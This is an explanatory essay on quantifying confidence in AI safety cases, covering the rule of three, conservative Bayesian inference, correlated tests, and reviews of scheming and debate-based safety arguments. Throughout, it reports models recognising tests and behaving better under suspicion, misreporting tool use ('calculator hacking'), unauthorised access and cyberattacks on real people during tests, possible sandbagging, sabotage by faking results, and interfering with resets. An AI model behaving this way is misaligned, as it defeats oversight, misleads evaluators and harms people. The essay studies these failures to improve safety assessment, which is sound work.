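Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3 / *n*, which is called the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1 per cent. With one failure, it would have been 0.16 per cent.

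This statement typically means that software with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 0.1 per cent, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before testing.

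The number of tests should include only those in which the failure could have happened and the graders would have noticed it. If graders catch only 60 per cent of failures, the limit rises to 0.17 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity. Many of those transcripts probably came from systems with no internet access, so the very small limit obtained by dividing 3 by 481 million would mean little.

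### The ratio between deployment and testing

Let the sensitivity parameter *k* be the failure rate in deployment divided by the failure rate in the tests. If the company claims that fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations contain the failure, and the tests put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, the claim holds as long as *k* is below 10. The value of *k* depends on whether risky requests are more common in deployment and whether the assistant handles the same request differently there. If more frequent risky requests could triple the failure rate, the difference in handling can raise it by a factor of only about 3.3 before the claim fails.

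OpenAI has published measurements that help show which values of *k* are plausible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur in real use, then checked the forecasts after the new model's release. The real rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the forecasts, in either direction.

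The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A company relying on a tipping point of 10 would have been wrong about this behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service, and Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

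These values of *k* apply to tests built from real conversations. Ordinary safety tests often use deliberately difficult prompts, which can push *k* below 1. They are also much easier for a model to recognise as tests, which can push *k* well above 1.

### When the model suspects a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

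Suppose the model also suspected a test in 96 per cent of the company's 3,000 tests, and that it always behaves well when it suspects one. Only the other 120 tests would then be informative, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 2.5 per cent, which is too high to support the claim of fewer than 1 per cent.

That is the worst case, because considering a possibility need not change what a model does. A less extreme analysis asks how many times more often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of the tests and never suspects one in deployment, then

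*k* = 1 / (0.04 + 0.96 / that factor)

| Times more misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test | *k* | Limit on the deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (suspicion has no effect) | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.19% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.43% |
| 16 | 10 | 1% |
| No misbehaviour at all under suspicion | 25 | 2.5% |

The tipping point is therefore a factor of 16. Someone who rejects the claim has to believe that suspicion suppresses at least 15 of every 16 failures.

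The share of tests that a model suspects is hard to measure. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment evaluation 27 per cent of the time. But when Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether the same transcripts came from a test, it answered yes for 99.99 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent of real conversations. Of 3,000 tests, about 2,200 remain if only the openly suspected ones are uninformative, which gives a limit of 0.14 per cent, but none remain if every recognisable test is uninformative. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studies models that act on a suspicion they never express, and warns that a monitor reading only their output would systematically miss it.

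Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, so *k* was below 1. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. The correct objective and a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The company should therefore ask what the model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it suspects one.

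A company also should not dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought the situation wasn't real. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in reconstructions, the model often argued without valid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such failures as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour would then count for less when the model suspects a simulation, but bad behaviour would still count in full. This seems right for a safety claim, since a model can be just as mistaken about what is real after release.

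### Changing the suspicion and measuring the effect

Experiments can estimate the factor in the table, and the easiest method is to change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, a factor of 4.9, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. In the illustration, a factor of 4.9 gives a *k* of 4.2, and the company's claim would still hold. But peralice calls the results very tentative, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line, in which case the true factor is larger.

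Developers can also intervene inside the model by finding patterns of internal activity that become stronger when a text seems artificial or test-like, then subtracting them while the model works. This technique is called steering. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, suppressing these patterns made the model mention tests less often and sometimes increased its misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* puts the increase at 0 to 8 per cent. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports a similar result for a later model, which became more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it.

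These experiments are close to what drug regulators mean by a sensitivity analysis. They keep the same target quantity, relax one assumption and could overturn the claim. They also measure the effect of suspicion instead of guessing it, which few of the other methods for judging plausibility can do.

The measurement is still rough. Steering may remove only part of the suspicion, so the real effect could be larger than measured. Steering may also damage the model in other ways, so developers need to compare it with steering along random patterns of the same strength. A rise from 0 to 8 per cent does not give a definite factor. If the 0 per cent came from 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three, and the factor could be anything from about 2.7 upwards, even ignoring chance variation in the 8 per cent.

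Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model whose real behaviour they knew, because they had trained it to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it write code in tests as it would in deployment, even though they had worked out the steering pattern from the model before this training. This is good evidence that the technique can work, though a habit trained on purpose may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any measure of test awareness must ultimately be validated with deployment data.

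The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, reports that a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity concluded that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour. A claim about deployment depends on that effect. If the 43 per cent of tests were uninformative, the limit from 3,000 clean tests would rise only to 0.18 per cent. If the awareness mostly made the model behave worse, those tests would not need discounting at all.

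### Starting from a partial belief

The rule of three uses nothing the company knew before the tests. Bayesian inference does, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify so much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced for safety-critical software in 2011, the assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the claim the least support.

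Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before testing, that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The company wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the acceptable rate most likely to produce a failure in the tests. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. A much higher rate would be worse for users but easier to detect: at 1 in 100, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is less than one in a trillion. The clean tests then change the odds in favour of the claim as follows:

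new odds = old odds × (1 − 0.0001)^3,000 / (1 − 0.001)^3,000 = old odds × 14.9

A starting confidence of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, rises to about 99.3 per cent, or 134 to 1. A starting confidence of 50 per cent rises to about 94 per cent. These figures use the worst-case prior, so any other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least as much confidence.

If the deployment rate is at most ten times the test rate, the same figures apply to the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations contain the failure. If only 120 of the tests were informative, they would multiply the odds by 1.1, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 53 per cent.

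The worst prior depends on the question. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to the probability that none of a given number of future uses will fail. With 90 per cent starting confidence and 3,000 clean tests, their formula gives at least a 72 per cent chance of another 3,000 clean conversations. The worst prior for this question places the remaining 10 per cent at a failure rate of 3.4 in 10,000, because a higher rate would probably have shown up already and a lower one would cause fewer future failures. For an assistant with millions of users, the chance of no failures is practically zero, so a company can only make claims about the rate. Salako and Muhammad also give a version that allows a fixed number of future failures.

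### Tests that pass or fail together

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that the company wrote 300 scenarios and made ten versions of each, and that the assistant either handles all ten versions of a scenario or fails on all ten. The 3,000 tests then give only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

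Salako and Zhao describe this kind of dependence with a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If this probability equals the failure rate, the tests are independent. If it is 90 per cent, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the limit is again about 1 per cent. If it is 100 per cent, every test has the same result as the first, so the other 2,999 add no information. The assessor states how likely the tests are to be positively correlated, and the method finds the worst prior for both unknowns. In an example about a nuclear safety system, Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

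A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that with even a small doubt about independence, confidence first rises and then falls as clean tests accumulate. The table applies its method to the assessor who starts at 90 per cent, with a 1 per cent doubt about independence.

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
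|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations should fail about ten times in 100,000 independent tests. If no failures are recorded, the better explanation may be that the tests cannot reveal them. Salako and Zhao mention that tests may be easier than real conversations and that graders may miss some failures. A model that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them would also have no recorded failures. For the company's 3,000 tests, roughly 3 per cent doubt about whether the tests can reveal failures is enough to bring the final confidence below 95 per cent.

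In their method, confidence doesn't collapse if the assessor has some reason to think the software is perfect. That can be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but they rule it out for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and it would be just as unreasonable for a language model. Confidence can also keep growing after a few isolated failures, because these show that the tests can detect something. A company whose assistant has passed every test could therefore run the same tests on a version deliberately trained to fail. If that version also passes, the tests are no good. If it fails, the graders and scenarios work, though the real assistant might still recognise the tests.

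### Where a starting confidence could come from

For conventional software, Salako and Muhammad list successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. The closest equivalent for an AI model is probably the record of its predecessors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on experience with earlier models, the company's training processes and an alignment assessment to argue that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It states its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which an assessor would have to turn into numbers.

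An earlier model's record is useful only if its behaviour carries over to the new model. By the rule of three, limiting the estimated rate of a misbehaviour to 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 conversations without it, which a widely used model produces quickly. But of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so no earlier record could have supported confidence about it. Confidence in a developer's whole approach can also fall. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

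The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If an alignment assessment has already raised the starting confidence to 90 per cent, the company cannot count the tests from that assessment among its 3,000.

Since a starting confidence of 90 per cent will be hard to defend for a new model, the company should also report the minimum its claim requires. An assessor must start with at least 56 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000 to reach 95 per cent after 3,000 clean tests. With a 1 per cent doubt about independence, the minimum rises to 67 per cent.

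## Finding which assumptions carry a safety case

The test results support only one step of the company's safety case. To claim that its assistant is safe to release, the company must also argue that its graders notice dangerous advice, that the assistant will behave in deployment as it did in the tests, that later updates will not change it, and that staff will act quickly if something goes wrong. An assessor can be fairly confident in each of these claims and still have little confidence that all of them are true.

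### From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

Suppose a safety case has seven parts, all of which must hold, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident in each. If the parts are independent, the assessor can multiply the seven figures, which gives 48 per cent. But if one fault, such as a badly chosen set of tests, would bring down all seven parts together, confidence in the whole could be as high as 90 per cent. If no two parts would ever fail together, the seven doubts of 10 points add up to 70, which leaves only 30 per cent. This lowest figure holds however the parts are related:

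confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − sum of the doubts about the parts

A backup argument can raise confidence in a claim. Suppose either of two arguments would be enough to establish the claim, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident in each. If they fail independently, there is a 1 per cent chance that both fail, so confidence in the claim is 99 per cent. But if the second argument fails whenever the first does, confidence stays at 90 per cent.

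| Structure, with 90% confidence in each part | Guaranteed | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven parts, all needed | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| Two arguments, either one enough | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Arguments about the same AI system tend to fail together, because they often rely on the same tests and the same staff. Multiplying probabilities as if the arguments were independent therefore gives too little confidence when a claim needs all of them to hold, and too much when any one would be enough. For example, suppose either of two arguments would support the claim, but both assume that the model did not recognise its tests. If the assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it did, the two arguments together cannot justify more than 95 per cent confidence in the claim.

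### Seven parts of a cyber-misuse case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. It requires the analyst to check that an argument is logically sound before putting numbers on it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to part of a published template, which argues that an AI system lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks.

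In the part of the safety case examined, the developer promises to take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and the shutdown must follow within one more. Each step has two components, its evidence and a claim that the evidence is sound. The seventh component is the claim that the three steps together are enough.

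Multiplying illustrative confidences of 60 to 90 per cent in the components gave 17 per cent confidence in the whole argument. The doubts added up to 150 per cent, so the lower bound on confidence was zero. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent and found that each component would need about 99.3 per cent. The two methods nearly agree at this level because small independent doubts rarely coincide. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims, and a full safety case has many more. They also write that adding up the doubts assumes independence, but the lower bound holds without it.

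A developer can divide the allowed doubt among the components of a safety case. A target of 95 per cent allows 5 points of doubt. If six components each account for half a point, the seventh can account for at most 2, so its tipping point is 98 per cent.

Each uncertain claim added to the case lowers the total, so a developer who leaves out a doubtful assumption gets a higher figure than one who states it. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts correct for this by hand. Barrett and colleagues criticise that adjustment as ad hoc and subjective. They suggest asking a panel of language models instead of human experts for the individual probabilities, to make them easier to reproduce. As with automated judges, agreement among the models would be weak evidence that an estimate is right.

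### Deciding which doubt to investigate first

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. The developer must eventually refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining risk openly. Since this takes time, Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes if they proved true. A score ranks the rest:

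score = (probability that the defeater is true + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

Each term in the score can have its own weight. In the paper's example, one defeater is that new kinds of conventional attack have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. Its estimated probability is 0.75, the gain from refuting it is 0.08 and the effort is 0.6, for a score of (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The other defeater is that managers under commercial pressure have ignored shutdown procedures. Its values are 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, for a score of 0.85. The developer should therefore investigate detection first.

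Barrett and colleagues advise testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. In this example, no positive weights could reverse the ranking, because the detection problem is more likely, matters more and takes less effort to investigate.

The formula is more questionable than the weights. Because it adds probability to gain, a defeater that is almost certainly true but makes no difference to the conclusion can rank first. Such a defeater, with a probability of 0.9, a gain of zero and an effort of 0.5, would score 1.8. If the formula multiplied probability by gain instead, this defeater would score zero, and detection would still score about four times as high as shutdown.

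### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In a safety case published in 2025 for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). This avoids the harder task of showing that the model's goals are good.

The argument has two branches. The first is that a model with bad goals would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Its stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans to get past the people overseeing it, and it would need at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, judging by its test results.

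The model supposedly needs both abilities, so showing that it lacks either one is enough, and if one set of tests fails, the other can still suffice. The invented figures below show what depends on the premise that the model needs both.

| Confidence in the premise | Confidence in each test result | Argument sound, if independent | Argument sound, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 79% | 70% |
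| 80% | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% | 85% |

Better tests cannot raise confidence in the argument above confidence in its premise. If the argument fails, the model may still be safe, but the argument gives no reason to think so. If either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both. With 90 per cent confidence in each test result, and assuming the results are independent, confidence that the model lacks both abilities is 81 per cent, compared with 99 per cent that it lacks at least one.

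### What the external reviewers found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, used Assurance 2.0 to examine the whole argument, focusing on the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind had supported the stealth requirement by arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind this argument and described it as an intuitive analogy. DeepMind had cited expert consensus for the situational awareness requirement, but the reviewers thought the cited sources showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

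Two software failures are counter-examples to the assumption that serious harm requires stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 an erroneous software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both caused harm because the software had access to an important system and ordinary checks failed.

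The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, whose losses fall below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Both examples are accidents, while the text of DeepMind's paper is mostly about deliberate, covert harm. But a model with similar access could make a similarly harmful change on purpose, and would have to hide its intention only once. If one accepts the reviewers' threshold, the CrowdStrike case refutes the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A company could still defend a narrower premise by showing that its own checks would catch such a change.

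The reviewers also argued that a model can gain abilities from the system in which it is deployed. It may learn about its surroundings from instructions and stored memory, and a series of steps that each look harmless may be harmful in combination. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on the tasks tested, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in deployment.

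They then wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument against a part on which the conclusion depends:

- DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed, the awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.
- Human overseers get tired and trust automated output too readily, while AI systems work faster, on a larger scale and with errors that repeat across copies.
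- Tests of a finished product are not enough for a high-risk system without evidence about how the organisation developed and manages it. Aviation and nuclear regulators would expect both.

### How much the review settles

Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the two groups had little other contact. The reviewers did not receive a description of the deployed system or a full risk analysis, and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Some of the gaps they list may therefore be in what DeepMind published rather than in its work. They also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise, although they judged it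 by the standards of a deployment decision.

The reviewers praised the original safety case for its clear claim, its thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them. They also called it unusually explicit about its own weaknesses. DeepMind had noted that a model might act too fast for its overseers, have some other superhuman skill that let it avoid them, or get more chances to cause harm than any employee. It had also acknowledged that commercial pressure might weaken oversight and that its stealth tests might not reflect real sabotage. The reviewers could criticise the safety case in such detail only because DeepMind had published it.

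DeepMind limited its conclusion to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months, so the case does not cover today's models. Newer models often recognise when they are being tested, so a new version of the case might have to rely on the stealth tests alone. Without the backup, the illustration's 99 per cent confidence that the model lacks at least one ability would fall to 90 per cent.

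Some of the reviewers have since extended the method. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to list the simplifications in a safety case and justify each as true enough for the decision. They call these simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for much the same thing as idealised assumptions. They found looking for them to be one of the most valuable additions to current practice. Reporting a tipping point for each simplification could make "true enough" more precise.

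### A safety case that tolerates mistakes

DeepMind's argument depends on what a model cannot do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety argument for a more capable system, which could cause serious harm but has been trained to be mostly honest. The system does AI research inside a company, and the main worry is that it will sabotage the work, for instance by faking results.

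During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question and a judge decides who wins. The aim is to make honesty the best strategy. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a point where neither could do better by changing strategy.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment stops that share from growing too large.
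4. The company's procedures can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The sketch rests on several idealised assumptions about training. It assumes that the debaters will not avoid a winning strategy to stop training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to guarantee this, and call it a major gap. The sketch also assumes that a debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw would take too much computation to find. The form of debate they have in mind may prevent such arguments, but only if small changes in the probabilities the debaters assign do not change the outcome. If that condition fails, the system gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

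Finally, the judges must be accurate enough. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic errors, such as a shared bias that a debater can exploit. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

### When mistakes come together

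The fourth claim is that sabotage would take many bad actions, more than the system can get past its training in one run. In the sketch, a run might last 12 hours in an isolated data centre, which the company then resets.

Suppose each run involves 1,000 decisions, the system is wrong in 1 per cent of them on average, and harm occurs only if at least 50 (5 per cent) are wrong in the same run. If errors are independent, a run will usually contain about ten, and 50 would be extraordinarily rare. But the average is also 1 per cent if the system makes 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others, and harm then occurs in 20 per cent of runs. This is the worst case, because harm in more runs would push the average above 1 per cent.

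| How errors occur | Chance of at least 50 errors in a run |
|---|---|
| Independently | Less than one in a million billion |
| In groups of 10 | 0.3% |
| In groups of 50 | 18% |
| Worst case with the same average | 20% |

The size of the groups matters far more here than a modest change in the average error rate. To limit harm to one run in 1,000 without assuming anything about grouping, the company would have to cut that average to 0.005 per cent.

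Buhl and colleagues account for coordination by assuming that the remaining errors could be as harmful as possible, since a scheming system would misbehave exactly where the judges cannot catch it. They propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from probability distributions for the error rate and the number of actions needed for sabotage. Whether this works depends on what the error rate describes. If the developer can show that the rate stays below 1 per cent in every run, the system can never reach 5 per cent. If 1 per cent is only an average over runs, the expected number of errors is ten, but the chance of harm could still be 20 per cent.

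Repeated checks also add less protection when they miss the same flaws. In the sketch, a version of the model checks each finished research paper in several debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes them all. If each debate catches 90 per cent of false papers, three debates together miss one false paper in 1,000 when their errors are independent, but one in ten when they all miss the same papers.

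Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors building up across runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the system might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model. Their argument also fails where a single mistake could be disastrous.

### Changing the inputs of a risk model

For a safety case about misuse, the developer can calculate risk directly and see which inputs matter. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do this for an assistant that could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team to get round the safeguards and records how long it takes. A numerical "uplift model" then estimates how much harm the assistant would add:

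risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce this chance by using up some of that time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

For example, suppose 50 people a year each spend two months on an attempt, and a success does $100 million of damage. Each month of work adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 2 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. If the safeguards double the time needed, each month adds 1 point. The yearly risk is then $50 million without the assistant and $100 million with it, so the uplift is $50 million. The company has set a limit of $75 million.

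| Change in the inputs | Uplift |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| 65 attempts a year instead of 50 | $65 million |
| Safeguards add 80% to the time needed instead of 100% | $61 million |
| Both | $79 million |

Only the two changes together break the limit. With 50 attempts, the tipping point for the safeguards is 60 per cent of extra time, which the company can compare directly with the red team's results.

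Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can make them all err on the side of caution. One of the six is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Another is that people will make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The safety case uses expert judgement as its evidence that these assumptions are cautious enough.

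They also simulate a sudden failure, in which somebody discovers a way round all the safeguards at once. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because attempts are slow, so a developer who can correct the problem within one month has time to spare. This three-month tipping point for the developer's response time would be much shorter if the harm took only days to carry out.

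Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and provide an interactive version in which readers can change them. They warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The model's output is average yearly damage, so it is the same for small, steady harms as for one disastrous year in which the same trick defeats everyone's safeguards, if the averages are equal. A developer who cares about the disastrous year has to report its probability separately.

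### Do the numbers give false precision?

Many of the probabilities in these examples are guesses, and multiplying them can make the result look like a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend caution with absolute probabilities, which they consider suitable mainly for less critical systems. The reviewers of DeepMind's case tried to quantify the strength of its evidence but published only verbal ratings. They explained that the probabilities would be highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlapped, and that the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing.

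In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) approach AI safety cases from traditional safety engineering. They point out that qualitative arguments are accepted practice in both fields, and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. They also describe a problem with the usual definition of risk as probability combined with severity. The severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability of it makes the risk infinite.

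Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing is only one of many steps. A precise calculation based on a finished model's test results would leave out most of the development process. It would also leave out any assumption the developer forgot to list, in effect treating that assumption as certain.

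These objections are convincing against a single headline figure. A regulator would learn very little from the claim that a system is "97 per cent safe" without knowing the assumptions about how the parts might fail together. But leaving out the numbers does not remove those assumptions. Someone who writes that two separate sets of tests give "strong assurance" is assuming that the tests would not fail for the same reason, and readers may not notice.

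Rough numbers can still show which assumption matters most, if the answer stays the same across the plausible values. In the illustration of DeepMind's case, the assessor was 90 per cent confident in each test result, so the chance that both results are wrong is at most 10 per cent, however they are related. Anyone whose doubt about the premise is greater than 10 per cent should therefore investigate it first, whether that doubt is 15 per cent or 50. A developer can report this ranking, and the range of confidences for which it holds, without giving a number for the safety of the whole system.
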